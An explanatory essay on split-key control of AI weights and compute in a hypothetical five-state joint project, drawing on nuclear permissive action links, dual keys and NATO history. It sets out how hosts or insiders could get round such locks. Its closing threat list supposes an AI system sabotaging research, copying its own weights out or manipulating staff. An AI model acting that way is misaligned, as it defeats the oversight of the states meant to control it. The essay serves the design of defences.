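# Multi-key control of AI weights and compute in a joint international project

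## What multi-key control is for

Under multi-key control of artificial intelligence, several states run an advanced AI project together, and each holds one part of the secret keys on which the project depends. The project's computers train a model, unlock a finished one or make it available to users only after enough states agree and supply their parts. The principle is old. Some bank vaults need two clerks to open them, and many nuclear weapons carry permissive action links, which are locks that prevent use without the right code.

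Multi-key control of AI has only been proposed, and no joint laboratory with such keys exists. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked UN members to explore an international institution for standards and verification. The United States and China had not joined as of 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither is among the nine states that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, in November.

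### Why a vote is not enough

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of data for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the weights until the model performs well. Training a frontier model therefore requires a large data centre, which must be located in some country's territory. Using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference, and running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training. The weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a usable copy and enough chips can run the model without permission.

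Suppose several states build such a model together and agree to make decisions by vote. The state where the data centre stands, the host state, controls the police, courts and power supply around it. If the host loses a vote and goes ahead anyway, the treaty gives the other states grounds for complaint but little else.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects allies in a US-led project to have influence because they can object and withdraw. The threat of withdrawal is strong while the project still needs their money, chips and researchers. It is much weaker once training ends, because a departing state cannot take back what it put into the weights, and the host keeps a working copy. Belfield cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, as a precedent. Britain and Canada contributed research and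 scientists, but the United States kept them out of the decisions and, after the war, denied them access to the weapon.

Multi-key control is for cases in which the host wants to carry on after the other parties have refused. It cannot prevent the host from cutting the others off, because whoever controls the building can always stop the machines, whatever cryptography is used. Split keys would not have helped the Dutch and other European users who abruptly lost two of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament that this happened solely because of an American decision, with no European say or right of appeal.

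### Encryption, signatures and split keys

Encryption scrambles a file with a secret key, in practice a long random number. The scrambled file is useless without the key, so a host state can store encrypted weights on its own disks for years and gain nothing from them. The protection weakens when the model runs, because chips ordinarily compute on decrypted weights, which are then inside machines that the host guards.

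A digital signature instead shows that the holder of a private key approved a particular message. The holder uses the key to compute a short code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that code. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Signatures suit orders such as "start this training run with this program". But a signature doesn't hide the message or, by itself, prevent an unapproved run. A machine has to check the signature and block any run without a valid one, and that machine too will usually be in the host state.

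Splitting a key means giving key shares to several holders, so that a large enough group can use the key but a smaller group learns nothing about it. With a proper method, each share looks like random noise on its own. Cutting the key into five runs of digits would be insecure, because any four holders together would have only a fifth of it left to guess. Private keys used for signatures can also be split, which lets a group of governments sign jointly.

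*Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026) describes a small example of the whole process, applied to surveillance video. The system encrypts the recording of each incident with a fresh key and gives every authorised member a share of that key. Members vote on whether to open the recording, and the system records each vote with a digital signature. If enough members approve, the recording opens, and this counts as an authorised decision under the design, not a breach. Keys to AI weights likewise enforce whatever rule the members agreed on, even when they apply it unwisely. The video system also reassembles the whole key after a successful vote, which may be tolerable for a recording but is much less so for weights that one of the members strongly wants to keep.

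### A consortium of five

In a hypothetical consortium, five member states share 100 votes. A has 40 votes and hosts the main data centre. B has 20, C and D have 15 each, and E has 10. Training a model, decrypting its weights and deploying it each require 67 votes.

Suppose the model is finished and A wants to deploy it. D and E are in favour, B and C are against, and the motion gets 65 votes, two short of passing. If the agreement is only a treaty, A's government can order the operators to start the model anyway, because they have access to the disks that hold the weights. If every stored copy is encrypted and the key shares of A, D and E together are not enough to decrypt it, the operators cannot carry out that order. A would first have to break the encryption, obtain B's or C's key share by theft or pressure, or find an unencrypted copy that somebody failed to delete.

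The last of these is the one to worry about. If the model was already running when A changed its mind, or if A's engineers copied the weights during training, the lock comes too late. The lock also doesn't stop A from training a different model on chips outside the project.

The rule also binds A's partners. B, C, D and E have 60 votes together, too few to unlock the weights. That makes A a veto holder, a member whose key share every group needs to unlock them. A host would probably not sign without a veto.

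### The published proposals

The proposals differ in what they lock and how many signatures they require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical mechanisms, credits Sastry and colleagues with a 2024 scheme in which a training run executes only once all the required parties have signed it. In the consortium, such a rule would let E, with its 10 votes, stop a run that members with the other 90 votes support. The main political objection is that a scheme that prevents any single state from acting rashly also allows each state to hold up all the others, whether from honest worry or to extract concessions.

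Belfield describes the same mechanism as "akin to distributing a veto". His paper covers both a treaty on advanced chips, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a joint frontier project of the United States and its allies. Surprisingly, he applies the mechanism to the treaty rather than the project. Chips would need every party's signature to run, which would make diverted chips useless to a smuggler. The joint project has no such locks. Belfield thinks that consensus or voting would risk gridlock or allow allies to outvote the United States, and he expects Washington to make the decisions and notify or consult the others. He may well be right about what Washington would accept. If so, finding a host willing to be bound is the hardest part of multi-key control, ahead of the cryptography.

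Governments can also jointly approve general rules instead of individual training runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) builds on a proposal to place an extra processor with each AI chip inside a protective enclosure. The processor attests to what the chip has done and can restrict what it does next. Several governments would have to approve the rules that these processors enforce. Aarne and Petrie argue that states could want each government to have a veto. A veto would be attractive because a state that can block a new rule need not fear that the others will use its own chips against it.

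Joint consent can be required without keys. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) allows training runs above a set size only after inspectors have approved them in writing, and either side's inspectors can withhold approval. The treaty's oversight body can also order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. This arrangement requires far less engineering than a key scheme, but a government could ignore an inspector's refusal. The treaty therefore relies on detection and fear of the consequences to deter violations, while a key scheme tries to make them impossible.

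*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, is the published plan closest to the five-member consortium. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The note is a work in progress that its author does not currently plan to pursue, and the author says many of its specifics are probably wrong. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and would have nine founding members. Five already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four are essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany).

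The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and the rest in other founding states.

Two technical safeguards would back up these votes. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts of them among the founders, so that decryption would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six out of nine). The data centres would also have kill switches within reach of every founder's leadership. Forethought says both safeguards are meant to guard against defection by the United States, which might otherwise take full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

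Encryption with split keys protects stored weights better than a simple kill switch does. The weights stay locked until enough founders supply their key shares, whereas a kill switch works only if a signal arrives and the hardware responds, and a host that has decided to defect will block the signal first. But encryption cannot stop a model that is already running, so the other founders then have only the switch. The plan does not explain how to build either safeguard. Its key rule also counts founders equally while its votes are allocated by investment, so the founders who can win a vote may not be the ones who hold enough keys to act.

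### How near the technology is

Ansari grades twenty mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Multiparty control of training runs gets the lowest grade, speculative, meaning it has no clear path to implementation. No prototype exists. The grade comes from a review of published work and takes the more cautious judgement where sources disagreed, so it is better evidence of how little has been built than of what a well-funded team could build. Some components are further along. Ansari grades remote attestation, a signed report from a chip stating which software it is running, as near-term where it builds on commercial products. It still needs research for use against a state that physically holds the chips.

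Shared control has worked once on a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute evaluated an Anthropic model with the help of OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. The model and the institute's confidential biology questions went into a secure enclave, a part of a processor built to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions, and the institute never had access to the weights. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. The trial is a modest precedent, because both parties wanted it to succeed and running one evaluation is a much smaller task than governing a training run on thousands of chips.

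Ansari leaves four questions about multiparty control open, and the consortium faces each of them in practice. The first is key management. B has to store its key share where neither a thief nor a disloyal official can use it, but still be able to produce it when a vote passes. Another is what to do when a signatory does not respond. If D's government falls and nobody answers, the system needs some way to tell silence from refusal. A rule that counts silence as consent would give A a reason to cut D's telephone lines.

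Choosing the signatories is no easier. A minister, a technical regulator and an international official would bring different knowledge and face different pressures. An official who lives in the host state is easier to pressure than one who lives elsewhere.

Ansari's last question is about delay. Long training runs stop and restart because hardware fails or engineers change a setting. Requiring fresh signatures from several governments for every restart would leave some of the world's most expensive machines idle while the project waited. A single approval for the entire run would avoid that delay, but the run might look quite different a few months after the members consented to it.

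## What nuclear locks and dual keys achieved, and where they failed

Governments have tried before to share control of dangerous technology located in one country. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases across western Europe. Under American law, only the president could decide to use them, but in a war allied crews would have flown many of the aircraft and fired many of the missiles that carried them.

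Around 1960 an American inspection team visited air bases in West Germany and Turkey. Aircraft carrying working nuclear weapons stood on the runway with a German or Turkish pilot in the cockpit, ready to take off at the first warning. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The team asked the sentry at the German base what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist who later ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

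Agnew's advice was better because the host country had other pilots. But one young man with a rifle was a poor safeguard against an allied army, and B, C, D and E would be hardly any safer relying on a few inspectors in A's data centre.

### Kennedy's order

Agnew proposed a remedy in a memo in early 1961. A small decoder would sit deep inside the bomb, connected by cable to a socket the crew could reach. Until the decoder received the right code, it would interrupt the circuits that arm the bomb. Anyone trying to bypass it would have to take the bomb apart and reassemble it.

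In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM-160), which ordered permissive action links (PALs) for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has pieced together the history of PALs from open records, attributes the order to worries about the host countries and about Soviet-bloc troops overrunning a base before anyone could use or remove its weapons (*When your security is too secure*, 2025). Many senior generals took the order as an insult. They thought Kennedy was too young and too liberal, and assumed he distrusted them.

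The generals feared that a lock might fail in a war. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), they accepted locks because a Soviet unit that captured a locked weapon could not fire it, so the weapons could go closer to the front, where the generals already wanted them. A host state might likewise accept split keys to get something it wants, if its partners would otherwise refuse to put their chips and money into a project on its territory.

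PALs changed a good deal over the following decades:

| Type | Code length | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Early combination locks | 3 digits, later more | Two people could each know half of the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch for missile warheads, which crews opened with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | Unlocking from the cockpit; later models limited the number of tries |
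| Category C | 6 digits | A lockout after too many wrong codes |
| Category D | 6 digits | Separate codes for different groups of weapons, for training and for disabling a weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Lockout and disabling of the weapon after repeated wrong codes |

The limit on guesses mattered more than the extra digits. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so a thief testing one every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours. If the lock shuts after ten wrong guesses (an illustrative figure), the thief has a one in 1,000 chance of opening it. With a twelve-digit code and the same limit, the chance falls to one in 100 billion.

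### Making a stolen weapon useless

Someone who can bypass a lock doesn't need its code. The earliest PALs were attached to a weapon's wiring, so a competent electrician with enough time could have connected the wires on either side. Designers responded by burying the device inside the weapon, in some cases with misleading labels to confuse anyone without the manual.

From 1961, engineers at the Livermore weapons laboratory worked on making the weapon ruin itself if anyone tampered with it, having given up on an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. In weapons with category D and F locks, a protective skin surrounds the sensitive parts, and piercing it or entering too many wrong codes leaves the weapon inoperative until the factory rebuilds it. Specialists writing in the 1980s believed that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory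 could not set off such a weapon without the code.

Outsiders cannot check that belief, because the designs are secret. Bellovin ended his research saying that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work. He advises designers of other security systems to find "the One True Mandatory Path" and block it. A nuclear weapon has such a path, since it cannot explode as intended unless enough electricity reaches the detonators. Bellovin also infers that the vital secret is not stored in the lock, so taking the lock apart would not reveal the code. By the same principle, A's data centre would not hold a complete decryption key.

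### Two officers under one government

The two-person rule guards instead against a member of the owner's own forces who acts alone. When a launch order reaches a control centre for Minuteman missiles, which are in silos in the United States, two officers compare the code in the order with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. If the codes match, the officers turn two launch keys at the same time, in keyholes too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre must then verify the order and turn its own two keys.

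From what Bellovin has read, every launch officer worked out independently that one person could turn both keys by fastening a spoon to one key, tying a string to the spoon, and pulling the string while turning the other key. The second control centre made this trick much less dangerous, because an officer who used it still controlled only two of the four keys.

The procedure verifies that a launch order is genuine, but not that it is sane. Harold Hering, an Air Force major, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. The president can order a launch without anyone's agreement. A two-person rule would therefore suit the vault where B stores its key share, since no single official should be able to use that share. But it would not restrain A as a state, because both of A's officers would take orders from the same government.

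### Owner's lock or mutual block

PALs and dual keys divide control differently, though people often describe them as the same thing. A PAL lets a weapon's owner keep control of it while it is in another country. The United States still has bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and it alone holds the codes. An ally can refuse to let its own aircraft carry the bombs, but the code gives it no say over what American aircraft do. Under a true dual key, each government holds something required to fire the weapon.

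The Thor missiles in England came closest. From 1959 to 1963 Britain had up to 60 of them, each with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. Lord Belstead, speaking for the government, told Parliament that Britain had owned and manned the system, apart from a small American force that looked after the warheads (Hansard, 1983). According to the Federation of American Scientists, American personnel attached to the squadrons kept custody of the warheads and received the American orders to release them.

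*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the keys worked. Each squadron received orders separately from the American Strategic Air Command and the British Air Ministry. At the end of a countdown of about 15 minutes, once authenticated launch codes had arrived, a British officer turned a key that started the launch sequence and an American officer turned one that armed the warhead. Either officer could prevent a nuclear strike by not turning his key.

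The original plan gave the Americans a further safeguard by storing the warheads away from the missiles. But getting a missile ready would then have taken between 24 and 57 hours, and British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 it was decided to fit the warheads permanently. An adviser had warned the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, that possession of a firing key would then be the only real control left, and that the British, who also had a key, could equally claim exclusive custody. An AI project would face similar pressure to keep its weights decrypted, because users don't want to wait for five governments to unlock a model.

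The keys were also less reliable than the agreement implied. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in all the missiles. Another officer remembered that finding ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses. No Thor ever had a permissive action link (PAL). Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis. They find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in each launch.

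On paper, both sides had equal power to block a launch, but the side with its own people around the missile had more power to do so in practice. A is in that position in the consortium.

Britain reconsidered a dual key in 1983, when American cruise missiles were about to arrive. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a study of NATO's nuclear decision-making based on declassified papers, records that ministers discussed moving from "joint decision" to "joint control", which meant a dual key. They decided against it because asking for a key would have implied that Britain had lost confidence in the United States, and Italy would have wanted one too. Britain still had an informal way to block a launch, since the missiles were supposed to leave their bases before firing and needed British cooperation to do so. A member that doesn't get a key share when the AI project is founded may find,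 as Britain did, that asking for one later implies distrust of its partners.

### Slow installation and eight zeros

During the Cuban missile crisis, four months after Kennedy's order, the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission.

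In 1974 an armed conflict broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey. The US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, learned that many tactical weapons (short-range ones for use on or near a battlefield) had no PALs, and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of them. According to Bellovin, the army and air force of one of the two countries apparently had a standoff over American weapons. Installing the remaining PALs took two more years, and even in 1981 about half of the American weapons in Europe had mechanical combination locks instead of coded switches. An AI agreement might similarly promise protected hardware but rely for years on the hardware already installed when it came into force.

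The best-known story about these locks comes from Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command. He said that Strategic Air Command set the code in every Minuteman launch centre to 00000000 because it feared the codes would not arrive in a war. By his account, the launch checklist required crews to confirm this setting until 1977. The Air Force later told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Read narrowly, this denial is compatible with Blair's account, since nobody has fired a Minuteman in war. Bellovin accepts Blair's version.

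Whoever is right, the motive Blair describes is believable. People whose job is to make a system work on demand will resent a lock that might stop it, and they are usually the ones who install and maintain the lock. A's engineers would have the same reason to keep an unencrypted spare copy of the weights, even if they were loyal.

### Ukraine had the warheads and Russia had the codes

Ukraine after the Soviet collapse in 1991 is the closest historical case to a host state that holds the machines but lacks the keys. It was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. In *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, Budjeryn (2022) counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 tactical weapons.

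Launch control stayed in Moscow, and only the Russian president had the briefcase and code that could authorise a launch from Ukrainian soil. Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues debate the details with Budjeryn in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Leonid Kravchuk, Ukraine's president, asked his specialists for a "blocking button" to stop a launch, but they could not build one. He had to rely on a spoken code shared with the general commanding the missile army in Ukraine, who was to refuse any order from Moscow unless Kravchuk gave the code.

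Ukrainian officials assured American diplomats that no missile would be launched without President Kravchuk's order. No crisis ever tested this veto, but Budjeryn argues that it was procedural and depended entirely on one general's loyalty.

It was also unclear who had physical custody of the warheads. Budjeryn first wrote that Moscow had kept the central warhead stores, then accepted Steven Pifer's correction that Ukrainian forces had taken them over in 1992. Governments in a crisis could make the same mistake that a leading historian of the subject made three decades later. The status of the tactical weapons was even less certain. Polina Sinovets cites a Russian general who said that Russia's nuclear forces were not fully equipped with PALs until 1993. Moscow may not have known which of the weapons in Ukraine had locks, and it hurried to take them all back. Kravchuk suspended the transfers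 in early 1992, but Ukraine's defence ministry, then heavily under Russian influence, resumed them without the civilian leadership's consent.

Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain full control differ. TIME reported that senior Russian officers thought breaking the codes would take six months to a year, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) attributes an estimate of 12 to 18 months to Western analysts. Neither estimate deserves much weight, since nobody tried it and the Russians had an interest in raising the alarm. In an Arms Control Today interview, *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), Budjeryn says only that Ukraine could technically have done it "with some effort". But all three accounts treat the codes as an obstacle that a capable state could overcome, given time, so a lock of this kind gives other governments some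 months to react.

Even full control of the warheads would have been of limited value to Ukraine. The intercontinental missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, which made them poorly suited to deterring a neighbour, and Ukraine lacked the industry to maintain and replace the warheads. It still used its custody to bargain, agreeing in 1994 to give the warheads up in return for reactor fuel, help with the cost of dismantling missiles and bombers, and security assurances that Russia later violated. A host with encrypted weights could similarly bargain by threatening to delete them or to switch off the machines. Unlike warheads, weights can be copied, so the other members can weaken that threat cheaply by keeping encrypted copies of their own.

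### NATO never settled how to decide

In December 1991 the US secretary of state, James Baker, suggested that a single authority over the former Soviet nuclear weapons could be based on collective decision-making. NATO's record was not encouraging, since *No Annihilation Without Representation* shows that the alliance spent decades discussing how its members would jointly authorise the use of nuclear weapons and deliberately left the answer vague.

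One of many proposals came from the strategist Klaus Knorr, who suggested in 1963 that all 15 members should decide by consensus in peacetime, but that in war a group of five should decide by majority. The United States and Britain, the two nuclear powers in the group, could both vote against a nuclear strike and be outvoted by the three countries without nuclear weapons. The study calls this "scarcely credible", understandably, since the three would have had to rely on the two they had outvoted to fire the weapons.

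The consortium avoids Knorr's problem because A holds a veto, so the other four members can never order it to run a model against its will. They only need to be able to stop A, and a key lets them do that. In 1962, NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, had proposed either weighted voting, which is closer to the consortium's system, or letting a small group of states decide. The United States accepted neither proposal.

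Its main objection was that if all 15 allies had to agree before NATO used nuclear weapons, any one of them could prevent their use, and the Soviet Union might conclude that NATO would never manage to respond. American officials also worried that an enemy could paralyse the alliance by destroying the communications its members used to consult each other.

The Europeans were divided over having a veto, sometimes within a single government. A veto would have let them stop the Americans from starting a nuclear war in Europe, but if every ally had one, it might also have blocked the weapons meant to protect them. West German officials wanted to be consulted about weapons used on or from German soil, but feared that a slow decision would lead to more destruction there. Some in the Danish government preferred not to be involved, because voters who knew that Denmark had influence would press the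 government to say no.

The compromises did not require allies' consent to nuclear use. In guidelines adopted in Athens in 1962, NATO promised consultation if time and circumstances allowed, but expected very little of it after a Soviet nuclear attack. In 1968 the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected, including those on whose territory the weapons would be used, but none of them gained a formal veto. Donald Rumsfeld told a NATO meeting in 1974 that consultation was not meant to produce a collective view.

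Exercises did little to fill the gap. In 1975, messages between commanders and capitals moved so slowly that American officials became concerned. According to a critical review of the 1977 exercise, players tended to skip the complicated procedures by which 15 nations would go to war. Military staff or stand-ins usually played the politicians, so the people who would have had to decide got little practice.

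Much of NATO's difficulty came from deterrence, which works only if the enemy expects the allies to approve a launch quickly. An AI consortium can usually tolerate a slow decision, even one that ends in refusal. If B needs a week to study a training run, the chips sit idle for a week, which is expensive but far less serious than losing a war. This advantage shrinks if the members believe that a rival outside the project is about to overtake them. A would then have the same argument that Washington had for acting first and consulting afterwards.

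### What carries over to AI weights

For a designer, the most useful feature of the PAL is that it keeps the code separate from the weapon. For stored weights, modern encryption does this better than any PAL. A 12-digit code is safe only because the lock limits the number of guesses. If A copied a file encrypted with such a code onto its own computers, nothing would limit the guesses, and a machine testing a billion codes a second would try them all in about 17 minutes. A random 256-bit key, a common length today, has too many possible values for any computer to search. Ukraine might have broken into its missiles within a year or so, but a year of engineering would not open a properly encrypted file whose key is stored elsewhere.

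The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once somebody has a usable copy of the weights. Warheads can be counted, so when the last one left Ukraine in June 1996, governments knew that Ukraine had none. A model's weights can be copied without changing the original, and whoever runs the machines may also control the logs that would show the copying, so nobody could certify that a government had handed over its last copy.

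For the same reason, self-destruction protects AI weights less well than it protects warheads. A warhead that ruins itself when a thief cuts into it is useless to him. An AI chip with a similar tamper response can erase the keys and weights it holds, but not a copy on a disk in another building. Agnew's sentry could have prevented the bomb's use by shooting it, but a guard in A's data centre could not rely on destroying a server unless he knew it held the only copy of the weights.

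Stolen weights are also easier to keep than warheads. Warheads need specialised maintenance, and Ukraine would have had to build much of the industry required to provide it. Weights don't decay, although newer models may surpass them, and a host state already has the chips and electricity to run them.

A nuclear weapon also stays locked for years, is unlocked shortly before use, and is destroyed when used, whereas a model has to stay usable for as long as it serves people, which may be months. By then, A could already have copied the model's weights during training.

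## Decide which actions need consent and where to put the locks

A lock on a nuclear weapon only has to prevent an unauthorised explosion, but a joint AI project has to prevent several kinds of unauthorised action, which can happen at any time over months or years. A member may object to one of these actions and accept the rest, so the designer has to start by listing them.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a short list of actions that would need consent in a project run by the US government alone. A supermajority of the project's board would have to approve the start of pre-training (the long main stage of training), the move to post-training (the shorter stage that refines the model), the first use inside the project, and each later grant of access to more data, systems or computing power. Before each vote, the engineers would have to argue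 that going ahead was safe. The list is a good start, but it works only if people who lose a vote obey. Five governments cannot assume they will, so they also have to put locks on actions that a single government could leave to its security staff, such as moving a file.

Seven actions cover most of what a member of the consortium could do with the model against the others' wishes:

- starting a training run
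- continuing it past a checkpoint, which is a copy of the partly trained weights that engineers save at intervals
- decrypting the weights to run the model
- fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that changes how a finished model behaves
- copying the weights to another site
- releasing the model to outside users
- changing the software that enforces the other rules

Fine-tuning is easy to overlook because it needs little computing power. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) warns that people who can fine-tune a model without supervision could probably remove its safeguards easily.

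Stopping a training run is not on the list of actions that need consent. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a run immediately, but longer halts would need more senior approval. A joint project would give up little by adopting this rule, since the host can stop the machines anyway.

The members also have to decide how often a long run should pause for their consent. They could tie the requests to computing power, as AI companies already do for safety tests. In 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's rules called for new tests each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. If the consortium voted at every doubling after the first 1% of a run, the run would pause at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64% of the planned computation, and six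 votes over several months seems bearable.

### Four kinds of lock

Encryption suits weights in storage and in transit. It cannot stop a training run from starting, because there are no trained weights to encrypt yet. It also cannot let a member run a model while preventing that member from fine-tuning it, since both require readable weights.

A signed job order can make that distinction. The order names the program, the data and the machines, and the chips run nothing else. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable foreign states, would have AI chips check a signature on all their code, down to the small routines that make up a job. It would also ban interactive programming on machines that hold the weights. An attacker might still chain approved operations to leak data that none of them leaks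 alone. The chip's firmware (its built-in software) could check the order of operations, or engineers could fuse them into larger routines and test those for leaks. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training.

Chips can also require a licence, a signed permission to keep working. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that every government in a group, or a majority of them, might have to sign it.

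Network and power switches are the simplest locks. Thiergart and colleagues propose physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and the link carries one megabyte a second (illustrative figures), copying them out takes about 23 days. This works only if the weights are far larger than the model's ordinary output. It defends well against a thief who has broken into the network, but A could get around the limit by laying a second cable.

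Power switches have a similar weakness. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a data centre with no outside connection cannot have a remote shutdown device. Even the US president would have to act through a designated person inside the project. In A's data centre, that person would be subject to A's laws.

Network limits are also becoming a weaker barrier to large training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites Google DeepMind research in which training across separate groups of chips achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed.

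One network lock would be outside the host's reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes splitting a model so that one data centre holds most of the weights and another holds an essential part, such as a single layer (one of the successive steps in the model's calculation). If B held that layer, A could not run the model without B's machines, and B could withdraw consent by switching them off. However, A might train a replacement for the missing layer, and the split would slow every answer.

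### Locking a model while it trains

Al Ramiah and colleagues use the term "model locking" for a scheme in which chips encrypt the weights as they train them. An extra processor beside each AI chip, like the one Aarne and Petrie describe, encrypts any piece of the weights on its way out. Researchers can still train and test the model, but the stored files are useless without a key that an oversight body controls. The consortium needs a more advanced version, in which several parties would have to decrypt the weights jointly.

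Computer engineers also use "model locking" to mean altering a finished model so that it performs badly on any chip without the right secret key (*LLA*, 2025). This helps a company that sells models stop customers from running them on unlicensed chips. It does little to give a group of states joint control, because the company alone decides which chips get the key.

Encryption has to begin with the first checkpoint. Engineers save checkpoints so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work, and each one is a model that somebody can run or keep training. If A kept a readable checkpoint from 90% of the way through a run, it could finish the training alone for a tenth of the cost. Checkpoints from the first day are nearly worthless, but if encryption began later, the other members would have to trust that A had deleted every earlier copy, which A could not prove. The members therefore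 need to create their key before training starts.

Encrypting every checkpoint doesn't protect the weights while they are in use, since ordinary chips can't do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Thiergart and colleagues accept that sensitive data "must exist unencrypted during computation" and would protect the parts of the chip where this happens against physical tampering. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that secure enclaves could in principle protect a model at every stage from pre-training to everyday use, but would make training harder to set up and debug.

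Al Ramiah and colleagues expect model locking to need one to five more years of research. They also concede that it would not stop the laboratory that trained a model from misusing it internally. A's staff would operate the consortium's machines, so the members also need control over which jobs run on them.

### Consent to decrypt and consent to run

Nobody can withdraw consent to decrypt the weights once a readable copy exists on ordinary servers. Suppose all five members vote in March to decrypt the weights onto such servers in A's data centre. In April, B and C learn something alarming and want to stop the model. They can destroy their key shares, but the model will keep running because the readable copy doesn't need a key.

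Now suppose that the weights are readable only inside chips that check job orders, and that each order lasts a week, so the members must keep renewing their consent for the model to run. If B and C refuse to sign the next order, A, D and E have only 65 votes between them, too few to approve it, and the model stops within a week.

This second kind of consent is useful only while no readable copy exists outside the chips that check the orders. A vote to decrypt should therefore release the weights to particular chips and never to people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to do this. Each chip has its own private key, and the project encrypts the weights with the matching public keys, so no other chip can read them. The members would then also know where the model could run. But this protection fails if someone can extract the keys or the decrypted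 weights from a chip. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), which studies locks for commercial models, warns that a fully functional copy can leak from an enclave after a developer distributes a model to customers.

Publishing the weights is the most extreme case of an action that partners cannot undo by withdrawing their consent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares published weights to the encryption software of the 1990s, when governments failed to restrict exports because anyone could copy the code. Letting outsiders use a model that stays on the project's machines is much easier to reverse because the project can close the service, although users keep the answers they have received.

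Belfield suggests that a joint project might transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each participating state. A copy in B would make B's users less dependent on A. But it would also make B a host, and the other states could not recall B's copy unless B's chips enforced the same rules as A's.

Some members may want access that nobody can revoke. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could place a sealed model on another state's chips and give that state permanent private use of it. E might value such an offer if it feared being cut off, but E could then keep running the model after the others had found it dangerous.

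### Who might try to break the locks

Six adversaries matter for the rest of the design:

- The host state, A.
- A coalition of members that lacks 67 votes but pools its key shares, staff and machines, as A, D and E might.
- An insider who works for the project or for an agency that keeps a key share.
- A chip vendor under national orders.
- An outside thief. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.
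- The AI system itself, which might sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the data centre or manipulate the staff.

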